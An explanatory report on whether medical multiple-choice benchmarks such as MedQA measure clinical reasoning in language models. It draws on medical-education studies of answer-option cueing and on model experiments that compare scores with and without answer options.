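# Multiple-Choice Medical Benchmarks, Clinical Reasoning, and Open-Ended Questions with Checkable Answers

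## Medical multiple-choice benchmarks and the claim that they test clinical reasoning

A medical multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions, each with a short list of possible answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply) and count how often it picks the right answer. Most of the questions come from exams that medical students and doctors take, so a model's score seems comparable to a doctor's. Researchers use these benchmarks often. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) cites a tally of 519 studies of language models in health care, in which 44.5% tested medical knowledge, including with licensing-exam questions, and 5% used data from real patient care.

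Few people dispute that a model with a high score has absorbed a great deal of medicine, but it is contested whether the score also shows clinical reasoning, the work of getting from a patient's complaint to a diagnosis and a treatment. *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024), a survey of the field, says the multiple-choice format assesses "critical thinking and clinical reasoning skills" as well as recall. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, now the best known of these benchmarks, and described its source examinations as tests of doctors' knowledge and ability to make clinical decisions. Other users are more careful. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) say they picked MedQA because it let them compare many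 models under one scoring rule, not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

### The parts of an examination question

Here is an invented question of the usual kind.

> A 61-year-old man wakes at night with severe pain in his right big toe. The joint is red, hot and swollen. A month ago he began taking a diuretic for high blood pressure. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped crystals and no bacteria.
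>
> Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Septic arthritis
> B. Gout
> C. Pseudogout
> D. Rheumatoid arthritis

The case description is called the stem, or a vignette when it tells a patient's story. The question after it is the lead-in. Option B is the key, the answer the examiners consider correct, and the other three options are distractors. A good distractor seems plausible to someone who half knows the subject. For example, an infected joint is also red and hot, and pseudogout also leaves crystals in a joint, though of a different shape. The question is closed-form because the answer must come from the list.

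A few lines of software can mark multiple-choice answers. Freyer and colleagues told each text-generating model to return one letter from A to D, compared the letter with the key, and divided the number of matches by the number of questions. They counted refusals and garbled replies as wrong. But Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found in early trials for *Medmarks*, an open collection of 30 medical benchmarks, that models lost marks for correct choices in an unexpected format. They rewrote their marking program to accept the letter, the text of the answer, or both.

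Blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average. If a candidate knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 60%, which researchers commonly take as the pass mark for MedQA, therefore corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers. Partial knowledge raises the score further, since a candidate who can rule out two wrong options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Some newer benchmarks offer ten options to reduce the effect of guessing.

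### Four benchmarks and their present scores

MedQA's questions come from real and mock medical board examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan that are free online. The American part, which is what most researchers mean by "MedQA", has 12,723 questions, including a test set of 1,273. Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and randomly deleted one wrong option from each question to stay within the fair-use rules of copyright law. This left four options and raised the expected score from random guessing from 20% to 25%. They also sorted a sample of 100 American questions by type, and 98 described a patient.

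*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger than MedQA, with 193,155 four-option questions from two Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 words, against roughly 117 in the American part of MedQA. Such short questions leave little room to describe a patient, and most ask for a fact, such as a drug, a dose or a procedure.

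*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model reads research results and contains no patient cases. It uses research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce a heart-rhythm disorder afterwards. The model reads the article's abstract with the conclusion removed and answers yes, no or maybe. Someone who answered yes every time would score 55.2%.

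The last of the four is part of MMLU, a general benchmark introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). MMLU has 57 multiple-choice tasks on subjects from psychology to physics. Its Professional Medicine task uses questions from the United States licensing examination. Researchers usually combine the medical subjects, including anatomy and clinical knowledge, into one set of 1,089 four-option questions, as in *SEMA-RAG* (2026).

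| Benchmark | What a question asks | Options | Questions in the usual test | Human reference | High score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (American part) | Diagnosis or management of a described patient | 4 | 1,273 | 87% | 96.9% |
| MedMCQA | Mostly a single medical fact | 4 | Often a sample of 1,000 | 90% | 83.8% |
| PubMedQA | Whether an abstract supports a yes, a no or a maybe | 3 | 500 | 78% | 81.6% |
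| MMLU, medical subjects | Facts and some patient cases | 4 | 1,089 | About 87% (Professional Medicine only) | 93% |

Scores on MedQA have risen fast. The best system Jin and colleagues built in 2020 scored 36.7%. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) gives later scores of 60.2% in 2022 with Codex, an OpenAI model, and 86.1% in 2023 with GPT-4. In October 2026 the best of the 15 text-generating set-ups that Freyer and colleagues ran reached 96.86%, with 40 wrong answers out of 1,273. In April the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) still had o1, a model from 2024, in first place, with two much newer models within 0.15 points of it. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated.

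Scores on the other benchmarks have changed less. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026. The best MedMCQA score was 83.8%, still below the human figure, and the best PubMedQA score was 81.6%, almost the same as GPT-4's in 2023. The MMLU figure in the table, from Yang and colleagues, is for a model of modest size, so larger models may well score higher. That model's score fell to 54% when the questions were in Yoruba.

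The human reference scores deserve some suspicion because "above expert level" means something different on each benchmark. The 90% for MedMCQA is the average for the top candidates, and the 78% for PubMedQA is the performance of a single annotator. Jin and colleagues gave no human score for MedQA because examinees vary so widely, from the best students, who get nearly full marks, to the weakest, who fail.

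*Beyond MedQA*, a survey by Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), points to standardisation and easy marking as reasons developers like these tests. Developers don't have to pay doctors to read the answers, and two laboratories with the same key will mark the same reply the same way. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about 60 dollars to put 3,076 questions to twelve models. Developers can also train models on these questions by rewarding the correct letter. However, scores can vary between runs. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options on one small reasoning test, the scores of xAI's Grok 4 varied by 11 points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order was fixed.

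### What clinical reasoning involves

Clinical reasoning means gathering findings, forming a ranked list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), choosing tests, reaching a diagnosis and deciding on treatment, all under uncertainty. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) groups the work into three stages: generating hypotheses, gathering evidence to separate them, and combining the evidence. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan et al., 2026) describes it as a cycle. For example, a hot, swollen toe suggests gout or infection. If it is gout, the joint fluid should contain needle-shaped crystals. The doctor examines the fluid and either confirms gout or starts the cycle again.

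An examination vignette has done part of this work before the candidate begins.

| Stage | In the clinic | In the gout question |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering findings | The doctor decides what to ask and what to examine | The stem supplies the findings and leaves out most irrelevant ones |
| Forming and ranking possible diagnoses | The doctor has to think of them | The options supply four, and the candidate ranks those |
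| Choosing tests | The doctor decides whether to take joint fluid | The stem reports the result |
| Reaching a diagnosis | The doctor weighs the evidence and may stay unsure | The candidate does this, but has to commit to one option |
| Deciding on treatment | The doctor and patient choose | The question stops short of it |

Xiao and colleagues make the same point about first consultations, where a doctor starts without the history or test results and has to obtain them without wasting questions or tests.

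The table slightly understates what the format can test, because other lead-ins leave other stages open. Some MedQA questions ask which test to order next, and others ask for the best treatment, which a candidate can seldom choose without first working out the diagnosis. In one question, a 57-year-old man has a wasted forearm with weak reflexes on one side of the body and a stiff leg on the same side, and the lead-in asks what is associated with the cause. The correct answer is a mutation in a gene called SOD1. Neither the stem nor the options name the disease, so a candidate who reaches the answer by reasoning has to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, and then recall that this mutation causes an inherited form of it. A question like this requires several steps of inference, but the examiners have still chosen the findings, and each question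 tests only one or two of the stages.

Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can do well on examinations and still be weak at clinical judgement. They tested what they call System 1 models, which return a probability for each option at once and write no text. They measured the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model for each task averaged 0.94 on medical knowledge and 0.83 on clinical judgement from text. On MedQA the best model reached 0.99. But when the task was to assign emergency patients to levels of urgency, the best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses. The models had the relevant information, so the shortfall lay in weighing findings, which examinations are supposed to cover. Related models that write text did three to five points better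 on average over 32 tasks, but that average does not show how they did on triage.

### The critics' argument

Critics of the benchmarks tend to make several points at once. Put in order, these points form a five-step argument, and the following sections test each step.

1. A score supports a claim about clinical reasoning only if it is hard to earn without such reasoning.
2. The answer options supply information that a clinic does not.
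3. A chosen letter shows neither how plausible the model found its answer nor the steps by which it got there.
4. So a high score does not support the claim that the model reasons clinically.
5. Open questions with one checkable answer repair this, and machines can still grade them.

Step 1 is a rule about evidence, and applying it means asking what besides reasoning could produce the score. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest two possibilities: a model may recognise the answer among the options, or it may remember the question from its training text, since these benchmarks are widely available online. To test for memory, they showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models did this for about a quarter of the questions, which is a lot. But 56% to 71% of all questions, depending on the model, were ones the model answered correctly and could not reconstruct.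 Memory may help, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the score.

Freyer and colleagues tested decision models, the same type that Yang and colleagues tested. These models write out no reasoning, yet they scored up to 89.08% on MedQA, above the usual figure for human experts. A model can therefore reach an expert-level score without written reasoning, though it may still reason internally in a single pass. Freyer and colleagues also flagged 108 test questions that may refer to a picture missing from the text. Since the best model made only 40 errors in all, it answered at least 68 of those 108 correctly without any picture. Nobody has checked how many of the missing pictures mattered for the answer.

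Defenders of examinations can reasonably object that step 1 is too strict for tests taken by students. A licensing test need not contain clinical reasoning if people who pass it usually have the skill, and students who pass have also spent years on wards. A model lacks that experience, so linking its score to clinical reasoning requires separate evidence.

Step 2 concerns cueing, the help or misdirection that answer options give to whoever is answering. In tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were removed. The inference from step 2 to step 4 is not straightforward. If options helped all models equally, scores would be too high but would still rank the models correctly, which would largely satisfy a developer who only wants to know which model is better.

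In step 3, plausibility means how likely an answer is to be right given the case, compared with every possible answer and not only the four listed. Decision models give each option a probability, which is more informative than a letter. But those probabilities are divided among the listed options, so a model can give gout a 95% probability merely because the other three fit badly. Most models can also write out their steps when asked, but those steps don't affect the benchmark score.

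Step 5 is a proposal and needs its own defence. An open question has no answer options, so the model has to write the answer. A checkable answer is a short reference answer that a grader can use to mark the model's answer right or wrong. If we remove the four options from the gout question and keep "gout" as the reference answer, the model can no longer get the diagnosis from the list. Marking then takes more than comparing letters, because the grader has to recognise, for example, that "acute urate crystal arthritis" means the same thing. The question's other faults may well remain. The stem still reports what was in the joint fluid, so the model never has to decide to take a sample, and we learn no more about how the model reached its answer from "gout" than from the letter B.

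## Choosing an answer and producing one: evidence from medical students

The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which now helps to run the United States licensing examination, began using multiple-choice questions in the 1950s. Some state medical boards stopped recognising its examinations because they disliked the format. Medical educators have complained ever since, as critics of AI benchmarks do now, that a list of options lets people find answers they could not have produced. They have also tested this by giving students the same questions with and without options.

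### What the options do

Answer options can help in several ways when a student could not name the diagnosis in the gout question unaided. The student may guess at random among the four options. The student may also eliminate options using partial knowledge, for example by remembering that an infected joint would contain bacteria, ruling out septic arthritis and guessing among the other three. Or the student may read the word "gout" and remember that needle-shaped crystals go with it. This is recognition, which most people find easier than recall.

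Students can sometimes eliminate options without any medical knowledge. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* includes an example about a drowsy young patient with abdominal pain and thirst, in which three of the five options are low, high and normal blood glucose. Every patient has one of the three, so a shrewd student can ignore the other two options. Editors of professional examinations work hard to remove clues like this, but questions that teachers write for their own classes are more likely to contain them.

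Options can also mislead. In negative cueing, a student who would have written the right answer sees a tempting distractor and picks that instead.

In *Thinking differently*, Sam, Wilson and colleagues (2021) gave 21 final-year students at five British medical schools eight questions with options and eight without, then asked how they had reached each answer. On 77% of the questions with options, students said they had used the options to reach their answer. One student was unsure of the diagnosis until they saw a blood test for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, among the options, which "swung me definitely more towards multiple myeloma". Another, a strong student, thought a case looked like gout and became more confident because no option mentioned antibiotics, which an infected joint would have needed. In both cases, the student was choosing a test or a treatment, but the options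 also gave clues about the diagnosis.

The same study includes a clear case of negative cueing. One question asked for the first drug to give in mild to moderate ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Four of the eight students who had to write the answer got it right, compared with none of the thirteen who chose from a list.

Researchers usually measure cueing by giving a student the same question in written and multiple-choice form. A wrong written answer and a right choice count as positive cueing, and a right written answer and a wrong choice count as negative cueing. This count does not separate guessing, elimination and recognition, as van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023) acknowledge about their own figures in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*. The distinction would not matter to Schuwirth and Pearce (2014), who hold in *Determining the quality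 of assessment items in collaborations* that any right answer from a student who lacks the knowledge, or wrong answer from one who has it, invalidates the assessment. That seems too strict for elimination, because a student who rules out three conditions for good reasons knows something about all three, and doctors routinely rule out conditions in practice.

### The examiners' experiment

In most early comparisons of the two formats, the same students answered each question twice, usually in writing first and then from the list, so the second score included the benefit of having already seen the question. *Conceptual and methodological issues in studies comparing assessment formats* (Norman, Swanson and Case, 1996) listed eight conditions that a study must meet to show that two formats measure different abilities. But when a team mostly from the NBME later reviewed the literature, they found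 no study that had assigned matched questions to students at random.

In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) started with 100 questions from the clinical knowledge part of the licensing examination. They made an open version of each by deleting the options and rewording the lead-in, without changing the case description, so that "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" became "what is the most likely diagnosis". For a year from August 2018, every student who sat the NBME's internal medicine examination received four of these questions, two with options and two without, and never the same question in both forms. The examination usually counts towards the student's grade, so the students had reason to try. About 176 students answered each open question, in 60 characters or fewer. Physicians rejected 29 questions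 as too ambiguous to mark without their options, which left 71 to compare.

| Average over 71 questions | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Students answering correctly | 80% | 65% |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Time per question | 83 seconds | 105 seconds |

Discrimination is how well a question separates strong students from weak ones, measured here as the correlation between answering it correctly and the student's ability, as estimated from the rest of the examination. It was practically the same in both formats. The open questions took 22 seconds (27%) longer. Typing a few words does not take that long, so Mee and colleagues infer that students also spent longer thinking.

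The 15-point gap is an average, and the gap varied widely between questions. Thirteen questions were easier without their options, but some of these differences may be due to chance, because so few students answered each question that a difference of four or five points can arise by chance. The usual explanation is negative cueing by one very attractive distractor. Mee and colleagues checked whether these questions had an unusually popular distractor and found no significant sign of it.

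Four questions that were already difficult became extremely hard without answer options. The correct answer to one was "No further testing is indicated," but students asked for the next step in diagnosis without a list naturally name a test. In the other three, many of the students' wrong answers were variations on the distractors, which suggests that the examiners had anticipated well how a confused student would think.

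### How much of the gain is guessing

With *n* options instead of four, the earlier formula for blind guessing becomes

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

where *k* is still the share of answers known. If the students who know an answer are those who can write it, *k* is 0.65 in the NBME experiment. With five options the formula gives 0.65 + 0.35/5 = 0.72. The students actually scored 0.80, so random guessing would account for only 7 of the 15 points. Running the formula backwards gives the same shortfall. A score of 0.80 corrected for guessing among five options implies that students know 75% of the answers, ten points more than they could write.

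Random guessing contributed even less than those 7 points. Students who guess at random should spread evenly over the options, but on average only 1% of students in this experiment picked the least popular distractor. With five options, this means random guessers made up at most about 5% of the students, and a fifth of them, or 1% of all students, would have chosen the correct answer by luck. Almost all of the gain must therefore have come from elimination and recognition.

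Of every 35 students who would have failed to produce the answer without options, 15 (43%) chose it when options were given. Guessing at random among 2.3 options gives the same success rate, as if the typical student in this group had ruled out nearly three of the five options and then guessed. In reality, some must have recognised the correct answer outright and others eliminated nothing.

Sam, Westacott and colleagues (2019) measured this rate directly in *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*. They had 1,417 volunteers at 20 British medical schools answer 50 questions in writing, then the same 50 with five options each. Students who had written a wrong answer then chose the right option 42.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores were 21 points higher with options. The match with the American figure is partly coincidence, because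 the British students saw every question twice and the American figure subtracts any students whom the options misled. Still, it seems that somewhat less than half of the students who would otherwise fail a question answer it correctly when given options.

### Very short answer questions in medical schools

Medical educators call an open question of this kind a very short answer question. It has the same stem and lead-in as a multiple-choice question, but the student writes an answer of one to about five words. Much of the research comes from a group led by Amir Sam at Imperial College London, which hoped to remove the cueing of multiple-choice questions and keep their quick marking.

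*Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* (Sam, Hameed and colleagues, 2016) describes the group's first trial, in which 266 students answered 15 questions, first by writing their own answer and then by choosing from a list. On all 15 questions, more students got the right answer when they had the list. One question concerned a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones in the blood. Only 42 students wrote that they would test for ketones, and another 165 chose the test when they saw it in the list. A newly qualified doctor on a ward has to think of that test quickly and without a list.

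In a later study, *Very-short-answer questions*, the same group (Sam, Field and colleagues, 2018) had 299 students answer the same 60 questions with and without options, in random order. Students averaged 52.4% without options and 69.7% with them, but the gap was smaller among those who had seen the options first.

Van Wijk and colleagues, a Dutch team, repeated the design with 375 students, partly because so much of the evidence came from Imperial. In a first-year course on metabolism, students who began with the open questions scored 57.0% on them. Those who began with the multiple-choice questions scored 71.2%, and they did about as well on the open versions (72.3%) because they had just read the answers. The team therefore compared only the first half of each student's test. The gap between the two formats was 14 points in this course and 18 in a second-year course on abdominal disease.

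The results of these studies are more consistent on difficulty than on how well the two formats measure ability. In the Dutch study the open questions discriminated better, at 0.27 against 0.17 in the first-year course and 0.43 against 0.39 in the second. They were also more reliable, meaning that students who did well on some questions more consistently did well on the others. In the 2018 Imperial study reliability was 0.91 without options and about 0.85 with them. But in the study of 20 medical schools the median discrimination of the two formats was equivalent, and the NBME's figures for them differ by 0.01.

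*Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) combined several results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average across separate studies. Over 1,191 students, the average gap was −0.52 standard deviations, meaning lower scores without answer options, but it was not statistically significant (confidence interval −1.34 to 0.30). In one study, by Dhok and colleagues, students instead scored 1.05 standard deviations higher without options. After the reviewers removed that study, the gap became −0.86 (−1.01 to −0.70).

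The second figure looks very firm, and the reviewers rate it as high-certainty evidence, but it comes from only two studies. The first average covers six groups of students from three studies. The second covers the Dutch study and Potter and Mclachlan (2025), in *Assessing medical knowledge*, who compared parallel examinations over three years. It leaves out the experiment by Mee and colleagues and the Imperial studies. The reviewers removed the third study as an outlier, which is risky when there are only two others to compare it with. There was an independent reason to distrust that study, since its investigators had marked the written answers themselves by hand, but that was not why the reviewers removed it.

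The reviewers seem to have swapped the labels on their averages for discrimination and reliability. The review gives pooled values of 1.45 for discrimination and 0.43 for reliability on a transformed scale, which convert to ordinary correlations of 0.90 and 0.41. In the studies above, single questions discriminate at between 0.17 and 0.49, and whole tests have reliabilities between 0.57 and 0.91.

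### Why harder need not mean more valid

A test is valid to the extent that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Because students scored lower without answer options, Sam, Hameed and colleagues concluded that the options had hidden gaps in their knowledge, and that a test without them examines "nascent physician ability rather than ability to pass exams". Sher and colleagues reason similarly when they call lower scores a more authentic reflection of knowledge and clinical reasoning.

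A lower average score shows only that a test is harder. Printing an exam in faint type would also lower scores, without making it a better measure of medical ability. To show that a test is more valid, one needs evidence that it ranks students more accurately or that it predicts something outside the test. Mee and colleagues think the two formats measure nearly the same ability on different scales. If so, a medical school worried about cueing can raise the pass mark. Palmer and Devitt (2007) suggest this in *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education*, citing an 11-point advantage from cueing.

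Schuwirth and Van Der Vleuten (2004) argue in *Different written assessment methods* that a question's stimulus (what it asks) does more than its response format (how the candidate records the answer) to determine which competence it tests. With or without a list of options, a rich case that a student has to interpret tests the use of knowledge, and "What is the first-line drug for gout?" tests memory. Schuwirth and Van Der Vleuten would keep open questions for what multiple choice cannot test, and they consider multiple choice no less valid for everything else.

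Hift (2014) gives an example of such a rich case in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*. A wasted young woman has nosebleeds, swollen lymph nodes, oral thrush, a rash of small purple spots and a very low platelet count, and the question asks which treatment is most urgent. The options are HIV drugs, an antifungal, an antibiotic, a steroid and a platelet transfusion. All five are used to treat patients much like her, so students gain little by searching the list for clues. They have to infer that she probably has HIV, that her immune system is destroying her platelets, and that this is the more urgent problem.

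Hift also cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which scores on the two formats correlated at 0.92 when the questions had the same stems. If the students who do well with options nearly always do well without them, the open test adds little information about who is better. *Very short answer questions* (Puthiaparampil and Rahman, 2020) reports much weaker correlations, 0.44 and 0.32, from a small Malaysian study. But different groups of students took the two tests, so those figures cannot show whether the same people do well on both.

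Several studies found that open questions discriminate better between stronger and weaker students, which would be a stronger argument for them than lower marks, but difficulty alone might produce this result. In the simplest statistical model of a test, the information that a question gives about a student is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the student's chance of answering correctly. This value rises from 0.16 at 80% correct to 0.23 at 65% and peaks at 50%, while a question that everyone gets right doesn't distinguish between students at all. Mee and colleagues found in simulations that the added difficulty of open questions could by itself account for their better discrimination. They add that a harder licensing examination would measure most candidates more precisely but would be less precise near the pass mark, where precision matters most.

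Open questions also have the disadvantage of taking longer to answer. In the British study of 20 schools, reliability was 0.73 without options and 0.69 with them, for the same number of questions. But a student needs 105 seconds for one open question, and could answer about 1.27 multiple-choice questions in that time. The standard formula for the reliability of a test lengthened by a factor *m* is *mr*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the present reliability. With *m* = 1.27 and *r* = 0.69, the reliability of the multiple-choice test rises to 0.74, so the open format has no advantage at equal testing time.

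The best evidence on the other side comes from comparing examination scores with students' wider grades. *Identifying academic success and underperformance* (van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2026) used six real examinations at Leiden that mixed open and multiple-choice questions, and compared each student's score on each format with their average grade over the year or two. Among 902 first-year students, a regression predicting the average grade from both scores gave the open score a weight of 0.63 and the multiple-choice score 0.36, although most of the grades came from multiple-choice tests, which ought to have favoured the multiple-choice score.

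That result is hard to explain by difficulty alone, but it has limits. The two formats used different questions, and on first attempts they were about equally good at identifying the weakest fifth of the first-years. The average grades are themselves based on examination marks, and seem to include the examinations under study. None of these experiments compared students' results in either format with how they later treated patients, which would settle the argument.

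The equal discrimination in the NBME experiment also leaves room for doubt, because Mee and colleagues estimated each student's ability from an entirely multiple-choice examination. Their results show that open questions capture the ability that multiple-choice questions measure. If producing an answer also takes a separate skill, this method would not detect it.

The interviews by Sam, Wilson and colleagues come closest to observing reasoning directly. Students formed a possible diagnosis and tested it against the findings on 82% of the questions without options and 74% of those with them. They picked out the key findings of the case 38% of the time without options and 23% with them, and they relied more on examination tricks when they had options. So the options changed how students worked, but most students reasoned about the patient in both formats. The percentages are rough because there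 were 21 students.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Mee and colleagues agree that open questions may be preferable where a candidate has to generate the answer, as in the ketone test. The two sides still disagree about how much of medicine resembles that test. Potter and Mclachlan point out that real settings also offer cues. For example, a hospital's electronic order form lists the available tests, and a colleague may mention a diagnosis in passing.

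### Why models may differ from students

The strongest argument for multiple choice depends on how people learn. Students' scores with and without options correlate because they acquire both skills in the same years of study, so someone who recognises many diagnoses can usually recall many too. A language model learns from text differently, and could be much better at recognising an answer than at producing one. Developers also train some models by rewarding the correct letter, much as some students prepare only by drilling past papers, a habit that worried Sam, Hameed and colleagues. The correlation of 0.92 among students is therefore not evidence that the same holds among models.

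Some of the defence of multiple choice rests on practical limits that apply to students but not to models. Multiple choice gives more reliable scores per hour of testing, which matters for students because they tire and exam time is limited. A model can answer thousands of open questions overnight, so the remaining difficulty is marking the answers.

A harder test may be no more valid for students, but a developer needs harder questions to tell which of two strong models is better, whatever makes those questions hard. The best models now score about 97% on MedQA, where *p*(1 − *p*) is only 0.03.

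The two formats are easier to compare in models than in students. The Dutch students who had read the options carried the answers into the open questions, and this effect made many of the student studies harder to interpret. A model given the two versions of a question in separate sessions keeps nothing from the first when it answers the second, so it can take the whole test in both formats without the carryover that affects students.

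## How much language models gain from the answer options

Several research groups have tested language models on the same medical questions with and without answer options. Their results differ much more than those of the student studies. In one experiment, removing the options lowered the models' scores by 39 points on average. In another, it lowered the scores of strong models by about 4 points and raised those of small ones. This spread probably comes mostly from how the researchers prepared the open questions and marked the answers, and less from the models.

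### Scores with and without options

Early evidence suggested that models depend on the options much more than people do. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions that each have an open and a multiple-choice version, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B on it. The models scored 39.43 points lower on the open versions, about 17 points more than the 22.29 points people lost. The questions seem ordinary, because the drop for people is close to the 21-point gap that Sam, Westacott and colleagues measured among British medical students. But all three models date from 2024 or earlier.

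A year later, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, found much smaller gaps. They took questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU, left each case description unchanged, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite the lead-in so that it made sense without options. GPT-4.1 also removed questions it judged unanswerable without their options, such as those that ask for the exception in a list. The researchers then tested eleven models on the remaining 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 895 from MMLU.

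| Model | MedQA, with options | MedQA, without | Three benchmarks, with options | Three benchmarks, without | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 85.8% | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 84.6% | −4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 83.9% | 82.3% | 78.6% | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 83.1% | 82.4% | 79.9% | −2.5 |
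| Llama-3-8B | 61.4% | 72.2% | 65.6% | 70.6% | +5.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 65.7% | 73.0% | 64.6% | 69.9% | +5.3 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 62.9% | 74.4% | 65.4% | 72.0% | +6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 60.4% | 73.4% | 64.2% | 73.1% | +8.9 |
| MediPhi-3.8B | 57.1% | 72.3% | 62.6% | 72.1% | +9.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.5% | 67.5% | 55.6% | 67.5% | +11.9 |

All five large models did better with options, and all six small models did worse. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that distractors can hinder small models. That would be negative cueing, which students also show on individual questions. Over a whole test, though, only the students in Dhok and colleagues' study scored higher without options, and there was reason to doubt the marking of their answers. Marking may also explain why the small models scored higher without options.

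Nananukul and Kejriwal got the opposite result in September 2026. All twelve of their main models lost about 24 points or more without the answer options. Mean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA, and from 78.0% to 49.6% on MedBullets, a set of 303 cases that doctors use to prepare for the licensing examination. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from July 2026, did best without options, but its overall score still fell from 89.8% to 65.9%, a loss of about a quarter of its right answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, fell from 62.8% to 30.1% and lost about half.

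The number of points a model loses when the options are removed depends partly on its starting score. It therefore helps to calculate, among the questions a model fails without options, the share it would get right with them. This share was about 43% among students, compared with (82.3 − 50.9)/(100 − 50.9), or 64%, for the twelve models of Nananukul and Kejriwal and 22% for the five large models of Cocchieri and colleagues.

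### Two smaller gaps from 2026

In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) tested both models with and without answer options on 162 cases from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Clinicians marked the open answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with options and 88.9% without. DeepSeek's R1 scored 86.4% with options and 80.9% without.

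Neither gap was statistically significant, but 162 cases are too few to show that the options made no difference. Gemini 3 Pro got 11 cases right only with options and 8 right only without them, a net loss of 3 without options. For DeepSeek R1, the counts were 14 and 5, a net loss of 9. By a standard approximation, the DeepSeek R1 data are consistent with a true loss of about 0 to 11 percentage points.

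The researchers also ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine. Gemini 3 Pro's open answers cited 22.5 references on average, so the models may have looked up information. Search would help most when the model has to produce the answer itself, so it may have narrowed the gap.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on five-option questions from Polish examinations for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. The collection has more than 38,000 questions. The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English-language exams and 31 on the Polish-language ones.

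Those figures come from altered questions that still had a list, so they don't measure the effect of removing the options. In some, the model had to name every true statement or every correct answer. In others, it had to recognise that none of the listed answers was right. When a question had several correct items, the answer counted only if the whole set matched. Five statements allow 31 non-empty sets, so a blind guess succeeds one time in 31 instead of one in five. Much of the loss in accuracy may come from this stricter scoring.

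On the open questions, which formed a separate group, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% across the examinations, compared with 75.1% on all the original questions. The two figures cover different questions, so the 12-point difference is only a rough guide to how much the model gains from the answer options. The next-best model, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, scored 52.3% on the open questions, and the seven models with medical training scored between 15% and 46%.

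### Whether the same answer survives a change of format

Average scores don't show which questions a model answers differently when the format changes, so Cocchieri and colleagues gave each model every question in seven versions. Two were the standard multiple-choice form and the open-ended form. Each of the other five kept a list of options but always put the correct answer at D, removed the letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong options, or replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options".

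They then computed two measures of reliability. Let *a*ₚ(*x*) be the original option that corresponds to the model's answer to version *p* of question *x*, and let *N* be the number of questions.

ReCon = (number of questions *x* for which *a*₁(*x*) = *a*₂(*x*) = … = *a*₇(*x*)) / *N*

ReAcc = (number of questions *x* for which all seven *a*ₚ(*x*) are the key) / *N*

ReCon is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. ReAcc is the share on which it is right every time. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% accuracy over the seven versions, with a ReCon of 62.8% and a ReAcc of 58.0%. MedGemma-4B, a small Google model with medical training, averaged 52.1%, with a ReAcc of only 3.3%.

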